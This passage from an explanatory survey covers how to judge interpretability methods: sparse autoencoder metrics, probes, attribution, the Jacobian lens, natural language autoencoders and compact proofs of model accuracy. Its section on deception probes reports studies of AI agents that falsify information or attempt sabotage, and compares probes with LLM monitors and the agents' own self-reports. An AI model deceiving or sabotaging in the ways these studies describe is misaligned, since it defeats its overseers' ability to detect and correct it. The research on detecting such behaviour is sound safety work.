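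Splice cost takes the output into account, but because it is an average, it can be low even when the SAE fails badly on rare inputs. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to a request for help with a weapon, and the SAE raises the loss on those tokens by 5 nats. The probability of the correct token falls by more than 99%, but the average loss rises by only 0.0005 nats. Splice cost also depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. If a model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the SAE changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the loss stays the same whenever the first word is the one that came next.

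Researchers can reduce the increase in loss from splicing an SAE into a language model without finding better features. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) describes adding a small trainable layer after a finished SAE. This gave about 60% of the loss improvement that came from training the SAE itself further, although the same features were active on each token as before. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers adjusted the language model to suit the SAE and reduced the increase in loss by 30–55%, but the SAE explains the original model no better than before.

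To understand one behaviour, it makes sense to test that behaviour directly. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by copying the strengths of five features from a sentence with a different subject. With features from the original top 50, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded features aligned with PC1, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, it worked about 65% of the time either way. So in three of the models, the features that raised the average loss most were useless for controlling verbs, and correcting the ranking only partly helped.

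A behavioural test can also mislead if it measures something slightly different from the behaviour. He and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so "I'm sorry you're having trouble, here is how to do it" would count as a refusal even though it offers help. A different problem arises when a test checks whether information survives in the reconstruction. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a training method that aims to preserve properties people can read from activations, while keeping the reconstruction error within 1% of an ordinary SAE's. Its formal guarantees apply to readouts refitted to the reconstructed activations, but the model's own later layers have fixed weights and may not be able to use information that a refitted readout can find.

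For a safety-critical system, people may care most about the largest possible error. That measure can be far too pessimistic if it includes activations that never occur. The SAE from the previous section, with directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1), turns the activation (−t, 0) into (0, 0) for any positive t, because none of its features gets a positive value. Its worst-case error over all activations is therefore unlimited. If no text ever produces such an activation, that result is irrelevant to how the SAE performs in use. A useful worst case should cover only realistic activations, but nobody has a full description of the activations that text can produce in a large model.

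## Probes, attribution and readouts in words

We can answer many questions about a model without reconstructing a whole activation. A developer may want to know whether a model's activations distinguish lies from honest answers, or a bank may want to know which part of an application led its model to reject it. Most methods for answering such questions don't reconstruct activations, so we have to judge their errors in other ways.

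### What a probe detects

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes the probability

p = sigmoid(w · h + b),

where h is the activation vector, w is a learned direction and b is a learned constant. If w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −4, the activation (3, 4) gives sigmoid(5 − 4) ≈ 0.73, and (4, −3) gives sigmoid(0 − 4) ≈ 0.02. To train the probe, researchers collect activations from texts with known labels and adjust w and b until the probabilities match the labels.

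High accuracy on new texts shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe could read any positive x₁ perfectly from the first section's idle neuron, ReLU(x₁), although that neuron has no effect on the output.

To test for use in a real model, researchers can remove the probe's direction from the activation and let the model continue:

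h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w.

For h = (5, 0) and the same w, removing the component along w gives (3.2, −2.4), whose product with w is zero. If the model's behaviour stays the same, it doesn't depend on that direction, though the model may store the same information elsewhere. If the behaviour changes, the direction matters, but perhaps because it also carries parts of other features. An interchange intervention, which swaps in the value from another input, is a more specific test.

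### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Suppose it has to label the part of speech of each word in a sentence. If the activation identifies the word "walk", the probe can memorise that "walk" is usually a verb, even if the activation contains nothing about the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the two steps. Researchers first give each word in the vocabulary a random label, and then relabel the whole corpus accordingly. If "walk" happens to get the label "adjective", it keeps that label everywhere. The probe's selectivity is

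accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose two probes both label 95% of words correctly, but one scores 70% on the control task and the other 90%. Their selectivities are 25 and 5 percentage points. The second probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about the model, because more of it may come from the probe's own ability to learn the task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy at labelling parts of speech.

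*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can supply the random labels. Its prompting method scored 74% on a control task, only 20 percentage points below its score on the real one. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. An activation that identifies a word contains enough information to look up any label for that word, so low selectivity doesn't establish whether the probe supplied the labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, interprets low selectivity as meaning that we can't tell whether a probe relied on spurious features.

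Newer control tasks test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On average, the real probes' AUROC was higher than this control's by 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

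### Deception probes on new data

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on transcripts of AI agents that behave deceptively under pressure. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns raised a false alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

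Suppose that 100 of 10,000 cases are deceptive and that these rates apply to each case. The looser threshold would catch 57 of the deceptive cases and raise 198 false alarms. The stricter one would catch 19 and raise 99. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would raise far too many alarms to be practical.

The agents in this test were Gemini models, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read their transcripts. The probe therefore detects GLM's representation of a falsification in the transcript. It couldn't detect an intention to deceive that left no trace there.

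*Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes on a dataset of falsehoods and tests them on the activations of agents attempting sabotage in SHADE-Arena. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than either a monitor based on Kimi K3 or the agent itself when asked. The difference in AUROC was smaller, though probes still led for two of the three largest models. Probe performance kept improving up to 153,000 training examples, but it was far lower on the smallest model in each family. This is good evidence that probes can transfer to a new kind of dishonesty, although picking the best probe for each agent favours the probes if the choice depends on the same results.

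Probes trained only on honest behaviour have a further problem, which *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls perfect aliasing. In these examples, the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, so a probe may have learned either. If the true answer is "yes" but the instructions call for "no", the two possible probes give opposite results, and researchers can't tell from the training data which one they have. ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS had a similar ambiguity, because race correlated with age and criminal history. The paper cites a score of 0.374 for a truth probe on prompted deception, which is worse than guessing. Such a probe still detects something related to truth, but anyone who trusts its output will draw the wrong conclusion.

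Looking for a single deception probe may also be a mistake. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in their performance. Choosing the best universal probe raised the area under the curve by only 0.032. Matching probes to types of deception raised it by 0.108, but the researchers chose the matches after seeing the results. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that matching also helps when people know the type of deception in advance.

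### Integrated gradients

Attribution methods start from an output and score how much each input contributed to it. The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how it can fail with the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though x is the only input and the output is 1 higher than at x = 0.

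Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them and multiplies by the change in each input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

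The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". But the same total can be divided in more than one way. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) outputs 1 at (1, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients attributes 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, because x₁ is the smaller input along the straight line between those points. Shapley values average each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs can be changed. They give each input 0.5, because whichever input changes second raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one of these results "somewhat subjective".

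### The same score for opposite behaviour

A complete set of scores can also mislead about what would happen if an input changed. Suppose two loan models depend only on income x, measured from a baseline of 0:

f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = 3x − 4 ReLU(x − 1).

Both f₁ and f₂ output 0 at the baseline and 2 at x = 2, so every complete method must give income a score of 2 in both models. But near x = 2, a higher income raises the output of f₁ and lowers the output of f₂. An applicant who interprets the positive score as advice to earn more would therefore be wrong if the model is f₂.

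Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this result. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.
- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
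- The class of possible models includes functions that combine any behaviour in question inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this condition.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear. Suppose a user wants to tell from the scores whether a model has some local behaviour, such as rising with income, or a different one. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and specificity is the lowest over all models with the second. The theorem states that

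specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

and a coin flip already achieves equality, with 0.5 for both.

The proof constructs a model for any combination of local behaviour and score. Two models can therefore have the same score but different behaviours, whichever two behaviours we choose, and a user who sees only the score cannot tell them apart. For example, if one model is rising and the other is falling, a user who answers "rising" with probability 0.7 is right with probability 0.7 for the first model and 0.3 for the second.

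This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable for trained networks than for the models in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They varied single inputs by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction or size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. On simple tabular data, local methods such as the plain gradient could do better, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate input, whereas people usually look at whole areas of a saliency map.

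The theorem doesn't rule out other ways of answering the question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly. At incomes of 1.9 and 2.1, f₂ gives 2.1 and 1.9, so two runs are enough to show that its output falls between those incomes.

Correlated inputs make rankings of input importance unreliable for a different reason. If income and spending nearly always rise together, one accurate model may rely on income and another on spending. A ranking that stays the same for both models must either be wrong about one of them or leave the two inputs tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete (without ties) under such correlations.

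### Attribution as local approximation

When attribution methods disagree, they may be answering different questions. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all fit a simple model g to the network f around an input x₀. Each method minimises

E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)],

where ξ is a random change to the input and ℓ measures how badly g matches f after that change. The methods differ in the changes and in ℓ:

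| Method | Changes to the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small random noise | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise of a chosen size | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Scaling the whole input by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | Switching random sets of inputs off | Outputs |

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a slope of 0 at x = 2, but its average slope from 0 to 2 is 0.5. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by the input, 2, to get an attribution of 1. Both slopes are correct, the first for tiny changes around x = 2 and the second for the whole change from 0 to 2.

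Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation is accurate in every neighbourhood unless the network belongs to the simple class. Between 0 and 2, even the best straight line is off by 0.25 somewhere. The flat line at 1, which is exact at x = 2, is off by 1 at x = 0. They suggest choosing a method that would recover the network exactly if the network were linear.

How much we can infer about other inputs from a local explanation depends on what we already know about the network. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), the gradient at one point does not constrain a polynomial's values at other points if the polynomial can have any degree, because some polynomial fits that gradient and any finite list of other values. But the gradient is informative if it can change only at a limited rate. For example, if the slope is 2 and can change by at most 1 per unit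 of distance, a step of 1 unit raises the output by at least 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

Gradients of ReLU networks jump at region boundaries, which makes saliency maps look noisy. Smoothing the gradients makes the maps easier to read, but the result describes a different function. In the example, the slope at x = 1.25 is 0, but a quarter of the points within 0.5 of it have a slope of 1, so averaging over them gives a slope of 0.25. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah et al., 2025) calls this mismatch an "explanation gap". It measures how strongly a network relies on rapid variations in its input, and finds that explanations computed from smoothed versions of the network often have a significant gap. Making the network itself smoother can give simpler explanations without this gap, but developers would have to do that when they design and train it.

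### The Jacobian lens

A readout in words translates an activation into text. The older logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's final step, which turns the last layer's activations into scores for words. This assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. The Jacobian lens, introduced by Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), first translates the activation with a matrix:

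J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The derivative is a Jacobian that measures how a small change at layer ℓ and token t affects the last layer at token t′, which is either t or a later token. The method averages these Jacobians over token positions and a thousand prompts. As before, W_U produces the word scores, which rank the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

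Golden's method gives an exact matrix for one text, while the lens uses one averaged matrix per layer for all texts. The averaging is deliberate because it separates a general tendency to output a word from the activation's effect in one context. But it also cancels effects that change direction from one input to another. For the network that computes |x₁ − x₂|, the Jacobian is (1, −1) when x₁ is larger and (−1, 1) when x₂ is larger. If both cases are equally common, the average is (0, 0), so a lens would show no effect of either input even though the two inputs fully determine the output.

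To test whether the model uses what the lens shows, the researchers swap an activation's coordinates along the directions for two words and leave the rest unchanged. They also report that suppressing the representations the lens finds leaves models fluent but impairs their more complex reasoning. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

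Others have tried to reproduce the method on open models. *JLence* reimplements it for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models from the published description, and its Jacobians agree with a separate numerical estimate within about 1–2%. This agreement confirms that the Jacobians are calculated correctly, but not that the readouts are informative. *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt on an older, smaller model.

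In October 2026, Anthropic described preliminary work on an improved version, the J++ lens. Some token positions add very noisy Jacobians to the original lens's average, so the J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters, fits one Jacobian to each cluster and combines them with learned weights. These weights mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. The J++ lens also filters out spurious words. In Anthropic's tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did.

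The combined result is still a single matrix per layer. In the |x₁ − x₂| example, discarding one of the two cases could leave (1, −1), which is better than (0, 0) but has the wrong sign for half of the inputs. Discarding clusters because their readouts are poor also makes the lens less representative of the contexts in those clusters.

The J++ lens also borrows a modified way of computing Jacobians from another variant, the R-lens. The modification uses layer-wise relevance propagation and changes only the backward pass, which computes sensitivities. As a result, the J++ matrix is no longer a plain average of the model's true local maps. Sundararajan and colleagues criticised layer-wise relevance propagation because it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. That is a flaw if the scores are meant to describe the function, but not necessarily if they are meant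 to describe the mechanism. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matched pairs of J-lenses and R-lenses for eight models.

### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single words can't express a thought such as "the user is probably not a native English speaker". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead train two language models to pass an activation through a written description. The verbalizer receives the activation h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only z and returns a vector AR(z). Training minimises

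E‖h − AR(z)‖².

Both models start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer the activation comes from. They first learn from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads pieces of text and guesses what a model would be thinking about at the end of each. Then the reconstructor learns to predict activations from descriptions, while reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing from changing too much.

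The researchers report a fraction of variance explained (FVE, or 1 − FVU) of about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning, so the finished descriptions still lose 20–40% of the variance. They scale all activations to the same length first, which makes these figures hard to compare with those for sparse autoencoders.

### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

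The reconstruction loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Suppose a model has only two activations, one for texts about dogs and one for recipes. The verbalizer could write "cars" for the first and "weather" for the second, and the reconstructor could learn to recover both activations exactly from those words, giving an FVE of 1 even though both descriptions are false.

Something close to this happened in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one autoencoder on normal summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. They then used a judge model to check which claims in the descriptions were true of the text. The table gives the results.

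| Initial summaries | FVE before and after reinforcement learning | True claims before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The two versions ended with almost the same reconstruction score, although one produced true claims roughly ten times as often as the other. In the normal version, reconstruction improved while the descriptions became less accurate.

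One likely reason is that most of the reconstruction needs only a small part of the description. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that last word, FVE still reached 0.67. The false claims might also encode information about the text, if they vary with it in a way that the reconstructor can learn.

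Training did remove material that was useless for reconstruction. After the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps.

This model was small and trained on little data, and larger autoencoders do better. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same write-up reports an FVE of only 0.61, and accuracies of 64% for claims about a text's theme, 28% for claims about named entities and 24% for specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, while the writing got worse. In one example of a false claim, descriptions of a text about Korean history named a source that the text never mentions. In early runs without the initial summaries, the descriptions sometimes turned into garbled text while FVE rose.

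They looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the information the reconstructor uses is in the ordinary meaning of the text. The descriptions could still be false, because a false claim also keeps its meaning when it is paraphrased or translated.

Some checks help separate true claims from false ones. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often true. Deleting a true claim also usually harms reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though this difference is too noisy to settle individual cases. These checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can check against it, but there is no such comparison for claims about what the model is thinking. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it might infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

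Researchers can partly test a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activation at the end of the previous line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When they added a large enough multiple of this difference, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

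*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the information the language model receives. An encoder reduces each token's activation to 16 active concepts out of 32,768, and a decoder answers questions about the model using only these concepts. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to the answer. Readers can inspect the concepts behind an answer, but these may not look like evidence for it. For a question about whether a model assumed that a user was male, the relevant concepts included one for the name "Jeff" and another for "Luis", although neither name appeared in the conversation.

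## Proving how wrong an explanation can be

An approximate explanation can still be safe to use if there is a proven limit on its error. For the first section's small network, the formula x₁ − x₂ is too low by 2(x₂ − x₁) whenever x₂ is larger than x₁. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the error is never more than 2. A proven limit that holds for every input in a stated set is called a worst-case bound. If the inputs are also independent and uniformly distributed over that range, the formula's average error is 1/3. A proven limit on the average error is called an average-case bound.

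Scores such as FVU and splice cost are usually measurements on a sample, and a measurement alone proves neither kind of limit. Anyone who tries the formula on ten random inputs has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing ten with x₁ ≥ x₂ and finding no error at all. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, turns a measurement into an average-case bound. If every error lies between 0 and Δ, and the N test inputs are independent draws from the distribution, then with probability at least 1 − q,

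true average ≤ measured average + Δ √(ln(1/q) / 2N).

For Δ = 2 and q = 0.05, the margin is 0.77 with ten inputs and 0.077 with a thousand.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of a small transformer to prove how accurate the transformer is. The model has one attention head and no MLP block, and it has to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 such models from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 0.9992.

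The explanation is that the head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. When a number goes up by 1, its attention relative to the others is multiplied by about 3.4. In the sequence (50, 49, 49, 49), the 50 gets about 53% of the attention, and in (50, 7, 20, 12) it gets practically all. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on position left the average accuracy almost unchanged.

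Each theorem gives a lower bound b on a model's accuracy. Its proof combines a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this design and a record of that calculation for one model's weights. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by its number of arithmetic operations. A proof with no calculation can only establish that accuracy is at least 0. The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible sequences and gives the exact accuracy.

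An explanation makes proofs of intermediate length possible. Gross and colleagues use a method they call pessimal ablation, which keeps the parts of the model that the explanation covers and sets everything else to whatever values would reduce accuracy most. An ordinary ablation test sets the unexplained parts to zero or to typical values, and the model may do well by luck. Pessimal ablation rules this out, so any accuracy that remains must come from the explained parts.

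Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, of which one is brute force, one is cubic and 100 are sub-cubic. In the cubic proof, the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. This proof treats the direct path and the two parts of the attention head (QK and OV) separately, and it reduces each sequence to simpler ones with at most three different numbers. For (50, 7, 20, 12), these include (50, 7, 7, 12) and (50, 20, 20, 12). They prove that if the model is right on all the simpler sequences, it is also right on the original.

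The sub-cubic proofs do not check every combination of three numbers. They group together all numbers well below the maximum, and count the model as right only if it would still be right with the most harmful number in that group. If another number is too close to the maximum, they count the model as wrong without checking. The table gives averages over the 151 models. The last column estimates how many numbers the explanation leaves open, which the proof must calculate from the model.

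| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Numbers left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the "mean+diff" trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof is another 16 times shorter, but it guarantees much lower accuracy. The models actually get 99.9% of sequences right, so a bound of 0.702 means that the explanation was only enough to prove at least 70.2% accuracy in a proof of that length.

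The "mean+diff" trick shows how much a bound can depend on how a proof handles worst cases. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that both depend on y. When y is 0, both terms are 0, and when y is 1, they are 10 and −10, so the score is always 0. Taking the worst case of each term separately, with y = 0 for the first and y = 1 for the second, gives a lower bound of −10. The trick moves the average effect of y from the second term into the first before taking the worst cases. The bound is then 0, the score's actual value. In the sub-cubic proof, this step alone doubled the proved accuracy.

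### Faithful explanations give tighter bounds

Some sub-cubic proofs replace the table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern, in which a number's score depends only on its size. On average this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio differs between models. In models with a higher ratio, the replacement was more faithful and the same proof gave a tighter bound. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

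Across different kinds of proof, the ones that use more of the explanation are shorter but have looser bounds, because each simplification discards something the model does. We can therefore use a bound to judge an explanation only by comparing it with bounds from proofs of similar length.

This makes compact proofs useful for choosing between explanations, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider them promising because they account for many of the qualities of a good explanation. Their criteria were motivated by two contradictory explanations of networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposed a new explanation of such networks and turned both it and the earlier explanations into proofs of accuracy. The new explanation gave tighter bounds with more compact proofs, and the paper argues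 that the earlier ones don't fully account for how the networks behave.

The proofs also remain feasible when there are too many inputs for brute force. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof established an average accuracy of at least 88.4% in under two minutes. The task was still a toy one, though, and Gross and colleagues leave open whether the approach works for larger models. They also leave the difference between exact arithmetic and a computer's rounded arithmetic to later work.

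### How small errors compound

The main obstacle they found is that errors without a known structure compound in the proof even when they don't compound in the model. Suppose a hundred parts of a model each contribute an error of 0.1, with random signs. The errors mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 1. If we know only the size of each error, we have to allow for all the signs agreeing, which would make the total 10.

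Gross and colleagues met this problem in a single attention head. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. Multiplying the matrices first and then keeping only the strongest pattern in the result gives a small error. To save operations, they tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. They then had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, so their error bound was orders of magnitude above the true error and the resulting bound on accuracy was trivial. Multiplying out the matrices first would have avoided this, but it would have required the calculation they were trying to save.

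A better explanation might reveal why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short, readable reason exists, partly because other researchers found that even networks with random weights can correct errors. If they are right, a shorter proof would have to assume a cancellation that nobody can explain.

The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) derives a bound that passes from each layer to the next:

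error after layer l ≤ Kₗ × (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l.

Kₗ is the largest factor by which layer l can stretch the difference between two inputs. If every layer can double a difference and adds a new error of 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 102.3 after ten. Real errors rarely point in the direction that a layer stretches most, but the bound has to hold even when they do.

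### Proofs for larger models

The first compact proofs covered transformers without MLP blocks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to models with MLPs. It points out that earlier explanations of such models described an MLP only by running it on every possible input, which it counts as no understanding of the MLP.

Researchers also had to write each proof by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes how to construct a proof from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of several layers from one shared list of features. The same procedure would apply to any model with a crosscoder. The experiments used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The bounds were informative within a single MLP layer, but for the full model they were vacuous (so loose that they ruled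 nothing out).

Part of the error comes from features that affect the same neuron. If one feature contributes 3 to a ReLU neuron and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs 1, but a proof based only on the larger contribution would predict 3. In standard crosscoders, the largest contribution to a typical neuron made up 30% of the total absolute contribution. Penalizing the other contributions during training raised this share to 80%, but reconstruction loss rose by 20%. With a weaker penalty, using only one feature per neuron preserved 63% of the second layer's performance under the full reconstruction, compared with 10% for a standard crosscoder. These changes should make a future proof easier, but they did not yet give a useful bound for the whole model.

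Other researchers prove that a circuit agrees with the whole network over a region of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require that

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the region.

One possible circuit for the small network is the neuron h₁ alone, with h₂ fixed at zero. The network and the circuit both give 0 on the input (1, 1), so testing that point finds no error. If each input can vary by up to 0.1, the region includes (0.9, 1.1), where the network gives 0.2 and the circuit gives 0. The condition therefore holds for δ = 0.2 but not for any smaller δ.

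Hadad and colleagues check the condition by joining the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input. An existing verification program can then bound the difference between the two outputs. They can also prove that a circuit stays accurate when the removed parts take any values that can occur in the network on some input from the region. In their experiments on image classifiers, extremely small changes to the input could make circuits found by sampling disagree with the network.

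They also prove that circuits are minimal, but "minimal" can mean more than one thing. Suppose a network combines three components by XOR, which cancels equal bits. The components output x₂, x₁ and x₁, so the result is x₂. Removing any single component makes the result wrong, so the circuit is minimal if only single removals are tested. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves a correct circuit with one component. Their strongest definition therefore requires that no smaller correct circuit exists anywhere in the network, which is harder to check.

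*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks claims about a circuit with a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, and limits every claim to a declared set of inputs. After approaches that started from discovered circuits failed, the paper built a verifiable circuit by replacing the model's attention mechanism with a symbolic program. The proof covers the altered model, so it does not explain what the original attention mechanism did.

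### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

Average-case bounds are much easier to obtain for language models. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction and use the result to bound the original model's average loss. Their certificate starts from the inequality

R(M) ≤ R(proxy) + ε + Δη.

R(M) is the original model's average loss, in bits per token. The other three terms are:

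- R(proxy), the average loss of the model when it runs on the reconstruction and can use only features from a fixed list, which the researchers collect in advance from separate text;
- ε, the average difference in loss between the original model and the model with the SAE inserted;
- Δη, where η is the share of new inputs that need a feature missing from the list, and Δ is the largest difference in loss that one input can cause.

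They mix each prediction equally with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which keeps Δ finite and adds at most one bit to the loss on each token. They then measure the three terms on new text and add margins from Hoeffding's inequality.

They call a certificate non-vacuous if the bound is below the loss of a uniform guess. The table gives their results in bits per token.

| Model | Measured loss | Bound through the SAE | Uniform guess | Test sequences |
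|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.19 | 9.18 | 15.62 | 2,000 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.94 | 8.34 | 17.97 | 3,008 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.30 | 8.24 | 16.97 | 5,008 |

For Llama-3-8B at layer 30, the proxy's loss is 6.21, ε is 0.92 and η is 0.0029. With Δ at about 17 bits, the sum is 7.17. Adding the margins for 10,000 test sequences raises the bound to 7.92. The bound can be much higher when the list of features covers new text poorly. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal collected the list from an eighth as much text, it missed a needed feature on 25% of inputs, and the bound rose to 12.05.

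A uniform guess is a very weak standard for a language model. The certificate also counts the loss added by the SAE twice. Llama's own loss is 5.29, so the proxy's loss of 6.21 already includes the 0.92 bits that the inequality adds again as ε. If the list covered every feature, an SAE could raise this model's loss by up to 5.8 bits per token and still get a non-vacuous certificate, given enough test data. Layer 20 passed even though its SAE raised the loss by 3.45 bits and left the model's top choice for the next token unchanged only 36% of the time.

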